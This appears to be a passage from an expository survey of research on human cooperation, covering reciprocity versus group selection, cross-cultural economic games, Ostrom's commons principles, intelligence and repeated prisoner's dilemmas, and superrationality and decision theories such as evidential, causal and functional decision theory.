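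Other critics think that individual reciprocity explains most of what group selection was meant to explain. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested cases where the two accounts made different predictions. If punishment exists to maintain group norms, people should punish violators whether or not they stand to gain, but if it exists to secure better treatment, they should punish when doing so is likely to improve a relationship they can benefit from. The subjects behaved as the reciprocity account predicted in every such test.

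*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) used simulations to show how punishment could evolve in groups of up to 25. Punishers sometimes let free riders off, which limited their losses from punishing. A punished free rider cooperated from then on whenever that punisher was present, so punishers benefited directly. Individuals also belonged to several overlapping groups and kept meeting free riders whom they had not yet punished. Under these assumptions, cooperation evolved by individual selection alone. But the model did not allow anyone to punish cooperators, which people in many societies do.

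Henrich and Muthukrishna reply that such critics confuse two problems. Reputation and punishment explain why free riders don't take over, while group competition explains why the norms people enforce are useful. They are right that solving the first problem doesn't solve the second. But if people can recognise that a rule is bad and agree on a better one, they can also solve the second problem without group competition.

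In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues argued that repeated play and group competition each fail to sustain cooperation alone but succeed together. Their models let players choose how much to give, whereas most models of reciprocity only let them cooperate or defect. Each player has 1 unit per round, and any amount given to the other player doubles. If both always give everything, each gains 1 per round.

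Suppose Rose answers every transfer with 0.2 plus four fifths of what Bill sent. Two players who follow this rule soon transfer everything, as do two who answer with 0.8 plus one fifth of what they receive. The second, more forgiving rule can therefore become common by chance, as tit-for-two-tats can among tit-for-tat players. Then a newcomer arrives who answers with 0.25 plus half of what he receives, so he returns more than he received when the transfer is small and less when it is large. He gains 0.75 per round against players like Rose, which is less than they gain from each other, but he gains 1.17 against the forgiving players, so he spreads. Players who always return a little less than they received then displace him, and cooperation collapses.

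In the simulations, repeated play alone never sustained cooperation once such strategies were possible, even when pairs met 1,000 times. Competition between groups alone sustained it only if few people migrated, the richer group nearly always won and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. Repeated play and group competition together produced high cooperation under a much wider range of conditions, although only 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups. Groups that drifted towards exploitable strategies lost to groups that had not. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) reports a similar combined effect in two of the three language models tested.

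Efferson and colleagues compared their models with the behaviour of two peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Perepka and the Ngenika. Participants played a single round with a member of either their own group or the other. They opened generously with their own group and tended to return more than they had received, but opened low with the other group and tended to return less. Only the combined model reliably predicted this pattern. However, people who had simply learned as children to treat insiders better would behave the same way, so the experiment cannot confirm the pattern's evolutionary history.

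### The same games in different societies

If norms shape cooperation, people in different societies should play the same game differently. Henrich and colleagues tested this by running the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the proposal or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

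Student proposers in industrial countries offer about 44% on average. The averages in the fifteen societies ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one of 21 offers, although most were low. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with non-relatives. These two factors accounted for 68% of the variation between societies, but that figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

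A later project, which Henrich and Muthukrishna summarise, covered 33 communities, again from fifteen societies. People in larger communities were much more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. Most people in communities of about 50 would not punish, while many in communities of about 5,000 would punish any offer below an equal split.

Small communities can punish cheating even if their members rarely reject low offers in experiments. Over 70% of American adults rejected an offer of 10%, compared with 15% of villagers in Fiji, yet the Fijians made fairly high offers. In their villages, someone who breaks the rules loses the community's protection, so neighbours with a grudge can steal that person's food or pots while everyone else ignores it. These neighbours lose nothing by punishing, so the villagers have little experience of giving something up to punish, as punishers in the experiment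 had to. Smith adds that such differences may partly reflect sensible individual responses to local conditions rather than learned norms.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran public goods games with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. The games resembled Fehr and Gächter's, but each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Average contributions ranged from about 5 of 20 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen without punishment, and from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston with it.

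Much of this gap came from antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who contributed as much as they did or more. It was rare in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen. In some others, such as Muscat and Athens, high contributors were punished about as much as low ones, which removes the reason to contribute. A student who keeps 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 12, because contributing them would have returned 8. If punishment takes 15 tokens from free riders and none from contributors, contributing is better by 3. If it also takes 6 from contributors, free riding is better by 3.

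Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar offences. The direction of causation is uncertain. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) points out that antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation rather than result from it. In its own experiment, high cooperation led to more antisocial punishment.

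The effect of punishment also depends on the structure of the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015), a study in southern Europe, found that antisocial punishment did its usual damage in an ordinary public goods game. But when the group's result depended on its smallest contribution, sanctions raised contributions substantially and people used them less. In that game, one low contributor lowers the result for everyone, so punishing a high contributor makes even less sense.

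### Ostrom's answer to Hardin

Elinor Ostrom argued in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often discuss it and make rules for its use, which Hardin's herdsmen never do. Private ownership and state control are therefore not the only ways to avoid ruin. She compared long-lived commons with ones that had failed and found that the successful ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles.

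One of Ostrom's cases is a pasture like Hardin's. The villagers of Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, have grazed cattle on shared mountain meadows for centuries and put their rules in writing in 1483. Only citizens of the village could use the meadows, and an outsider who bought land there acquired no grazing rights. This meets her first principle, that everyone should know what the resource is and who may use it. The second is that rules should suit local conditions and divide upkeep fairly. From 1517, no citizen could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed over the winter, which tied the size of his herd to the hay he could grow. Owners also contributed to maintenance in proportion to their cattle.

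The third principle is that most users can help change the rules, as Törbel's cattle owners did by voting at a yearly meeting. The fourth is that monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Monitoring took little extra work in Törbel because the village already counted the cows to divide the cheese at the end of the summer. The local official who collected the fines there kept half. The fifth principle is that penalties should start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. A small first fine is enough for someone who made a mistake or had a desperate year, and it reassures everyone else that the rules still hold.

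A warden paid only from fines will never quite eliminate cheating. On the lake, overfishing gains a fisher 6 tons. Suppose the fine is 12 tons, the warden keeps half of it, and each check costs him 0.3 tons. If he checks more than half the time, overfishers lose more in fines, on average, than they gain. But once everyone obeys, he collects no fines and has no reason to keep checking. Checking is worthwhile for him only if at least 5% of fishers are cheating.

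The remaining principles are quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, a government that lets users make their own rules and, for large systems, several layers of organisation. Ostrom judged that Törbel met the first two and, as a single village, did not need the third.

Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, share out good fishing spots without a warden. The fishery was in trouble in the 1970s, and Smith cites it as a case of people designing a better institution for themselves after a decade of trial and error. Each September the fishers list the usable spots and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best places. Anyone who takes another fisher's good spot will meet its rightful user there, who has every reason to object. Ostrom still classed the arrangement as fragile because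 several of her principles were only weakly present.

Her examples of failure include Mawelle in Sri Lanka, where fishers also took turns but could not stop more and more nets from joining the rotation. Taking turns fairly helped little once too many people were sharing the catch. Groundwater users near Los Angeles had more success using the courts to establish how much water there was and who was pumping it, then negotiating limits. Neighbouring districts later borrowed the approach.

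*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) covered 91 studies and found the principles well supported. It also split three of them in two, for example by separating the boundaries of the resource from those of the group. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio and colleagues, 2016) examined 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that clear membership mattered more where the resource moves, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more where it doesn't. Rules that suited local conditions and shares that matched what people put in were important everywhere. A separate study of 130 jointly managed fisheries found that the best predictor of success was strong local leadership, which isn't one of the eight principles.

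These studies mostly compare cases that researchers happened to document, so they cannot establish that adopting the principles would rescue a failing commons. Communities whose members trust each other may find it easier both to write good rules and to follow them. But the cases refute the claim that a commons always ends in ruin. Hardin wrote in 1998 that his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

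### Morality as a set of cooperation rules

If communities keep arriving at similar rules for pastures and fisheries, they may have arrived at similar moral rules for the same reason. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of "morality as cooperation" holds that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. Returning favours solves the social dilemma, and loyalty to the group solves problems like the stag hunt. Bravery, deference to superiors and respect for property help settle contests in which a fight would hurt both sides. Dividing disputed goods fairly solves bargaining problems, and helping relatives follows from kin selection.

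*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of these seven behaviours. It found 962, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed that the thief feared nobody.

Smith takes this uniformity as evidence against the idea that groups drift into arbitrary norms. He concedes that groups with antisocial norms may have existed and died out. The study looked only for the seven behaviours the theory names, so it doesn't establish that all morality is about cooperation. Food taboos and rules of ritual purity need a separate explanation. Societies that approve of both loyalty and fairness may disagree about which matters more when an official must choose between a cousin and a better-qualified stranger.

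### The dispute over moralising gods

Monitoring is harder in a city than on a mountain pasture. Henrich, the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and others have proposed that belief in gods who watch people and punish wrongdoing helped societies grow, because such gods would see what the neighbours missed. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite experiments in which people who believed more strongly in such gods were fairer to distant strangers of the same religion. They also cite studies in which reminders of God made believers more generous, but Gomes and McCullough found no such effect in a preregistered replication in 2015.

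Historical data seemed to contradict the theory. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse et al., 2019) analysed 414 societies from 30 regions and concluded that moralising gods usually appeared only after a society had become large and complex. But for about 60% of the records, nobody knew whether people had believed in such gods, and the analysis had counted the belief as absent. Early and small societies leave fewer written records, so this made moralising gods seem to arrive late. In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021), Beheim and colleagues handled the gaps differently and the result disappeared. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their *Nature* article the same year.

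Whitehouse's team later published a new analysis with revised data and again concluded that complexity came before moralising gods, with warfare a more important cause of growth. The critics include Henrich, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, who have their own theory to defend. Neither side can easily determine what people believed before they left written records. Even if belief in moralising gods emerged late, it might still have helped large societies hold together.

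### Where cultural cooperation stops

Most of these mechanisms favour insiders. The Turkana, one of the Kenyan peoples in Handley and Mathew's study, consider it wrong to steal cattle from other Turkana, even distant strangers, but not from neighbouring peoples. If competition between groups spread such norms, some of the cooperation it produced was in raiding other groups. Reputation can have a similar effect. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, found that rules of thumb such as "the enemy of a friend is an enemy" are enough to divide a population into groups whose members cooperate only with each other.

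Even nonviolent competition between groups can increase cooperation within them. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found that competition greatly increased contributions in a public goods experiment and raised average earnings. In *The Inter-Group Comparison*, Böhm and Rockenbach (2013) increased contributions just by showing groups how another group was doing, with nothing at stake between them.

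Strong cooperation in a small group can also undermine cooperation in a larger one. An official who gives a public contract to his brother may gain respect in his family but lose it elsewhere. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, modelled people who belong to groups of both sizes and found that reputation in the smaller group often outweighs reputation in the larger one. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that populations with stronger clans and more marriage between cousins contribute less to strangers in public goods games and take revenge on punishers more often.

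Harmful norms can last for centuries because no family can safely abandon them alone. For about a thousand years, Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet, because a girl with natural feet had poor marriage prospects. The political scientist Gerry Mackie attributes the custom's rapid end to associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each family could then stop without ruining its daughters' prospects. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the rate of binding fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919.

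## Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

If better reasoning leads to more cooperation, then among people who share the same norms, those who reason better should cooperate more in the same game. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different universities and found that cooperation rose by 5% to 8% for every 100 points in a university's average SAT score. But students at different universities differ in many other ways, so a better test would sort similar people by reasoning ability alone.

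### Sorting players by a reasoning test

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) ran such a test in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. In their main experiment, 130 students at the University of Warwick took a Raven test, in which they had up to 30 seconds to identify the missing piece of each of 30 visual patterns. Two days later, students who scored above the median played in one set of sessions and the rest in another. The two groups had similar personalities and cultural backgrounds. Nobody told the students how the groups were formed, and of about a hundred students asked afterwards, only one or two guessed.

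The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one random partner after another. In each round, both players got 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, the match had a 75% chance of continuing, so it lasted four rounds on average.

Both groups cooperated equally often for about the first twenty rounds. After that, the high scorers' cooperation rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. Another 110 students played the same game with δ at 0.5. The table shows the strategies that Proto and colleagues estimated for the last five matches, and what a player would earn on average if everyone in the group used them. Conditional cooperators use strategies such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

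| | High scorers, δ = 0.75 | Low scorers, δ = 0.75 | High scorers, δ = 0.5 | Low scorers, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 4% | 44% | 60% | 77% |
| Cooperate conditionally | 87% | 53% | 40% | 23% |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Points per round | 46.3 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 27.3 |

At δ = 0.75, always defecting was a mistake for low scorers. It earned an expected 29 points per round, while conditional cooperation in the same group earned an expected 36. High scorers also decided faster and so played more matches, but this extra practice explains only part of the gap. After the same number of rounds, 21% of high scorers and 43% of low scorers were constant defectors.

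When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt good, high and low scorers gave similar answers, so the high scorers were not simply nicer. At δ = 0.5, cooperation stayed low in both groups, except in one of the four high-scoring sessions. Always defecting was the best reply for low scorers at that δ, and about as good as conditional cooperation for high scorers.

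The payoffs made cooperation unusually easy to sustain. A player who defects against a cooperator gains only 2 points and, if the partner responds with permanent defection, loses 23 in every later round. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 2/25, or 0.08, compared with 0.5 in the standard game. At δ = 0.75, trying to cooperate is worthwhile if the chance that the partner will reciprocate is at least 16%, compared with 33% in the standard game. The experiment shows that abler players are better at establishing cooperation when it is clearly worthwhile. But at δ = 0.5, most high scorers ended up defecting even though the required chance was still only 38%, so their advantage may not extend to games where cooperation is riskier.

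### Failing to carry out a plan

Proto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. They compare these to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In one test of goal neglect, people see pairs of letters and numbers and read out any letters that appear on the right. A minus sign means they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores more often ignore the sign, even though they understand the instruction.

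In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent mistake is to defect just after both players have cooperated. None of the strategies Proto and colleagues found calls for this. Against grim trigger, defecting gains 2 points immediately but loses an average of 69 over the rest of the match. Players with lower intelligence scores did it more often, and the damage accumulated because players became less willing to cooperate after a partner had defected.

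Even rare mistakes can end cooperation. If two conditional cooperators each make this mistake 2.5% of the time, about the average in these experiments, one of them will break off cooperation in 13% of their matches. If they each make it 5% of the time, this will happen in 23% of matches.

If the temptation of an immediate gain causes these mistakes, intelligence should matter less in games without one. Proto and colleagues tested this with three other games, again at δ = 0.75:

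- In a stag hunt, nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag.
- In the "battle of the sexes", players earn nothing unless they settle on one of two outcomes, which pay 48 to one player and 25 to the other. They can share the gains by taking turns, and breaking the pattern gains nothing.
- In a version with a compromise, both can yield and get 48 each, but a player who insists while the other yields gets 52 and leaves the other with 12. If both insist, each gets 10.

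| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a successful pattern | How often players broke it | Did lower scorers break it more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 4 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes | None | 1.9% | Weak evidence |
| Stag hunt | None | 0.8% | No clear difference |

In the stag hunt, both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, both groups earned about the same, although high scorers took turns more often. These results fit the explanation, but the estimates for these two games, which have no temptation, are imprecise. Almost everyone played the stag hunt correctly, which left little room for intelligence to make a difference.

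Personality mattered less than intelligence in the long run. When Proto and colleagues sorted students by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the difference faded with experience. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because their members were more wary of being the only one to cooperate.

### Playing with less able partners

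Outside the laboratory, people of different abilities usually deal with each other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) studied this in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, with 214 participants in Heidelberg and the same payoffs. Half played in groups sorted by test score and half in mixed groups. The low-scoring groups did better than their counterparts at Warwick, but they were still slower than the others to learn to cooperate and never quite caught up.

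Mixing the groups raised cooperation and earnings overall. Low scorers gained because they learned to cooperate faster, while high scorers lost somewhat. Over the first twenty matches, players in high-scoring groups earned about 2.5 points more per round than players in mixed groups, and players in low-scoring groups earned about 5.6 less. The high scorers' loss disappeared in later matches.

High scorers in mixed groups were also less likely to return to cooperation after a partner's defection than high scorers who played only among themselves. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose track of their own strategy. The more often players do this, the less conditional cooperation earns and the more players turn to constant defection. In contrast, people became more lenient when a computer randomly reversed their moves, perhaps because they saw no point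 in punishing a partner for a mistake the partner could not have avoided.

Telling players about each other's abilities can reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) showed each pair of players both of their test scores before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell because players who learned that their partner had a lower score trusted that partner less. In two early sessions of the Warwick experiments, by contrast, students learned their own score and the session's average, and they cooperated about as often as students in the other sessions. Knowing how able one's group is may therefore matter less than knowing that one's partner is less able than oneself.

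Lambrecht and colleagues also tested two versions of the battle of the sexes. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, players with the higher score tried to force the one they preferred, and coordination fell. When the outcomes were very unequal, disclosing the scores didn't significantly reduce coordination, and pairs more often settled on the outcome that favoured the lower-scoring player. The researchers conjecture that players used the difference in ability to decide who should give way.

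### Trust between strangers

Since even selfish players may cooperate in repeated games, a single exchange between strangers is a better test of whether intelligence makes people more selfish. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company. The trainees played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Each player had $5. The first could send all or none of it to the second, who could then send back any whole number of dollars up to $5. The experimenters doubled everything the players sent.

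If both players sent everything, each ended with $10. If neither sent anything, each kept $5. If only the first player sent money, that player ended with nothing and the other with $15. These are the payoffs of the standard game, counted in units of $5. A second player who cared only about money would return nothing, and a first player who expected this would send nothing.

When moving first, 67% of the trainees sent their $5. They profited on average, because second players sent back an average of $3.73, which doubled to $7.46. Trainees with higher test scores predicted the other players' choices more accurately in most cases and were more likely to send money, partly because they were more willing to take risks and expected more from the other players. Once Burks and colleagues controlled for both factors, the remaining link between intelligence and sending money was only marginally significant.

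Those explanations don't apply to the second player, who already knows what the first has done and gains nothing by returning money. High scorers still returned more than others after receiving $5, and less after receiving nothing. The effects were small, as test scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much trainees returned after receiving $5 and about 3% after receiving nothing. The editorial *Personality and Cognition in Economic Decision Making* describes another trust game in which people who were better at abstract reasoning were more likely to reciprocate.

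### Does thinking longer make people selfish?

Burks and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that abler people are better at learning habits of reciprocity. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in 2012 that such habits make people's first impulse cooperative. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and have reputations to protect, so they also cooperate by habit in a single anonymous game. If they stop to think, they realise that they would gain more by defecting. This idea, called the social heuristics hypothesis, implies that more reasoning should reduce cooperation in single games.

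In one of their experiments, some participants had to decide within ten seconds how much to contribute to a public good, while others had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. Contributions were 8.6 percentage points higher under time pressure, according to *Registered Replication Report* (2017), which repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories. In the replication, contributions were 0.37 points lower under time pressure, which is practically no difference.

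In the replication, about two thirds of the participants under time pressure failed to answer in time. Without them and the few who answered too early in the other condition, contributions were 10.4 points higher under time pressure. But excluding people this way can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose one third of people decide quickly and contribute 80% of their money, the rest decide slowly and contribute 60%, and time pressure affects nobody. Each condition then averages 67%. If the researchers exclude the slow deciders from the time-pressure condition only, its average rises to 80%, 13 points above the other condition.

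*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments involving 29,315 participants. The experiments tried to make people rely on intuition through time pressure, distracting tasks, mental fatigue or direct encouragement. Cooperation rose by 2.2 percentage points on average, about half of what an earlier meta-analysis by Rand had found when it kept participants who missed the time limits. There was no discernible effect without the six experiments that told people to follow emotion rather than reason. Such an instruction may also suggest to participants that the experimenters want them to be generous. *Altruism, fast and slow?*, which covers 22 studies of giving rather than cooperation, likewise found an average effect very close to zero.

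The results of individual studies still conflict. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reported independent support for the hypothesis, after twelve earlier studies from outside Rand's group had found no positive effect of time pressure. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021), about 1,600 people contributed slightly less under time pressure. Context may explain some of the conflict. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) found that time pressure increased cooperation when they described the game as a competition, but had no effect when they used the usual description. Teoh and Hutcherson (2022) argue in *The Games We Play* that time pressure changes which information people look at first, and that this depends on the situation.

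The average result gives little reason to expect that more thought makes people more or less cooperative in single games. But these experiments mostly compare a few seconds of thought with somewhat more, and they don't test whether a better reasoner would reach a different conclusion. What feels intuitive can also be learned. In the repeated games at Warwick, high scorers came to choose cooperation more quickly than defection, after they had learned from experience that cooperation earned them more.

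### Beyond the human range

The Heidelberg participants had estimated IQs between 76 and 127. Nearly everyone in the high-scoring groups eventually opened with cooperation, so the experiment can't show what further intelligence would add. An agent that never loses track of its strategy would avoid the accidental defections that spoiled cooperation among low scorers. This reliability helps only if the agent has chosen to cooperate, because it would carry out constant defection just as reliably.

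Better reasoning can also make people cooperate less. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and keep the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. Both do better if they pass for a while, but backward induction from the last turn implies that the first player should end the game at once. In a 2009 experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, people who were better at such reasoning came closer to doing this. The Warwick and Heidelberg matches ended at random, so backward induction gave the players no reason to defect.

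High and low scorers also share traits that an artificial agent may not share with people. The truck drivers who returned money after receiving $5 left themselves with less, and their intelligence alone can't explain why they wanted to. An equally capable agent that cared only about its own payoff would have kept the money.

A much larger gap in ability might also change how the stronger side behaves. When high and low scorers at Warwick played together without knowing each other's scores, their earnings converged, which suggests that the high scorers weren't exploiting the low scorers. But the players were all students at one university, and none could predict a partner well enough to be sure of getting away with exploitation.

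## Cooperating in a single game because the other player reasons alike

Repetition, reputation and punishment encourage cooperation by leaving defectors worse off later. Some theorists hold that sufficiently rational players would cooperate without them. In their view, Rose and Bill would hand over their caps in a single game, unobserved and without a contract, even if each cared only about their own payoff. Each would cooperate because the other reasons in the same way.

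### The symmetry argument

Anatol Rapoport, who later won Axelrod's tournaments, argued in 1966 that rational players would cooperate because they reason alike. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates the argument using the standard game's payoffs and two players, Rose and Bill, who are completely rational and know this about each other. Their situations are identical, so whatever reasoning convinces Rose will also convince Bill, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. This rules out the outcomes in which only one of them defects. Of the two that remain, Rose gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, so she cooperates. Howard notes that Rapoport did not press the argument and later supported a different solution.

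In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter made this argument much more forcefully. Two children in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If one of them first writes 49 and then corrects it, her correction changes only her belief about the other child's answer. Hofstadter thought the same was true of a rational player who switches from defection to cooperation. He called players superrational if they take into account that the others reason this way too.

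Superrational players could also choose at random. If both cooperate with probability x in the standard game, each earns 1 + x on average, so they do best by cooperating with certainty. In other games they need to randomise. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire offering twenty people a billion dollars for sending a telegram, but only if exactly one of them sends one. They cannot communicate with each other. If all twenty send a telegram, or none do, nobody wins. If each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only on one particular number, there is a 38% chance that somebody wins.

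### Hofstadter's trial

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once between cooperating and defecting, with that choice applying to their games against all nineteen others. In each game, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told his friends that they were all about equally bright and asked them not to consult anyone.

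Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Robert Axelrod was one of the defectors. Hofstadter complained that people had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be cheated than cheat, another friend didn't want to go on record as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were, so we can't conclude much from the trial about players who are sure of each other's rationality. But it does suggest that bright people don't reach superrationality without prompting.

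Hofstadter also described a game in which quick reasoning could do harm. Twenty people can each push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, all receive $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt, and holding back is worthwhile if each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to do so. A player who feels a slight doubt may realise that the others probably feel it too, which is a reason for greater doubt. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that brighter players would give in to it sooner.

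### How alike the players must be

Let p be the chance that Bill's move matches Rose's, whichever move she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 2 with probability p and otherwise 0, which averages 2p. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability p and otherwise 3, which averages 3 − 2p. Cooperating looks better if

2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 0.75.

At p = 0.8, for example, cooperating earns 1.6 on average and defecting earns 1.4. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)), which is about 0.71 in Hofstadter's game.

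It is easy to overestimate p by looking at how often players make the same move. If 95% of people defect and all choose independently, two strangers make the same move about 90% of the time. Yet cooperators and defectors alike would find a cooperative partner only 5% of the time. Rose needs to know how much more likely Bill is to cooperate if she does than if she doesn't. In the standard game, this difference must be more than one half for cooperating to give her the higher expected payoff.

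That is the condition r > c/b, under which natural selection spreads cooperation when cooperators tend to meet each other. Cooperation spreads whatever the cause of this tendency, but it is disputed whether a rational player should act on it.

### Evidence and causes

Rose's choice may be good evidence about Bill's, but it doesn't cause his. Under evidential decision theory, she compares her expected payoff given that she cooperates with her expected payoff given that she defects, so she accepts the calculation above.

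Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her choice would cause. She cannot influence what Bill does, so the dominance argument applies, and defecting is better by 1 even if she is certain their moves will match.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third approach, in which Rose treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would be best wherever that procedure is used. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and neither could show anything else unless arithmetic were different. Likewise, if Bill decides by the same procedure as Rose, she cannot coherently imagine herself defecting while he cooperates.

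Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary world where smoking is harmless to distinguish their functional decision theory from evidential decision theory. In this world, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often. Under the standard version of evidential decision theory, an agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under functional decision theory she smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on her decision procedure.

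The same distinction matters when two players make matching choices for unrelated reasons, such as habits from a shared upbringing.

| Rose's decision theory | Against an exact copy | Against someone whose moves match hers for unrelated reasons | Against a known causal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Evidential | Cooperates | Cooperates if the match is reliable enough | Defects |
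| Functional | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a functional reasoner stops cooperating when the opponent is a causal reasoner. So neither alternative to causal decision theory means always cooperating.

### Playing against an exact copy

David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) connects the game to an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take either a closed box alone or the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the box if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other leaves their $1,000. One way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of them in the same situation, and each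 prisoner is such a replica of the other, though perhaps a poor one.

Because the million is so much larger than the $1,000, Lewis's equivalent of p only has to exceed 0.5005 for the evidential calculation to favour leaving the $1,000. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same against a later challenge. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because a prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether they get the million.

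The best argument for cooperating with a copy is that both players end up with more money. With the same sums of money, two causal reasoners get $1,000 each and two functional reasoners get $1 million each. Leslie (1991) imagined having an exact double in another half of the universe, so that he could have a bird killed there by throwing a stone at one here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done.

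Defenders of causal decision theory accept that cooperative twins end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the twin case as one of several in which it pays to be irrational. He adds that whether cooperators or defectors do better depends on how one measures success. If we compare players whose partners cooperated, defectors get 3 and cooperators get 2. If we compare players whose partners defected, defectors get 1 and cooperators get 0. Defectors therefore always do better when the partner's choice is held fixed.

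Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards a choice that anyone can make, whatever reasoning leads to it. They grant that someone could design a game to reward a silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but deny that Newcomb's problem is like this. They also note that a causal reasoner would commit to leaving the $1,000 before the prediction if she could. By the same logic, a causal reasoner who expected to be copied tomorrow would commit today to cooperating, since this would cause both copies to cooperate. The disagreement is therefore about what to do once the copy exists and nobody has made a commitment.

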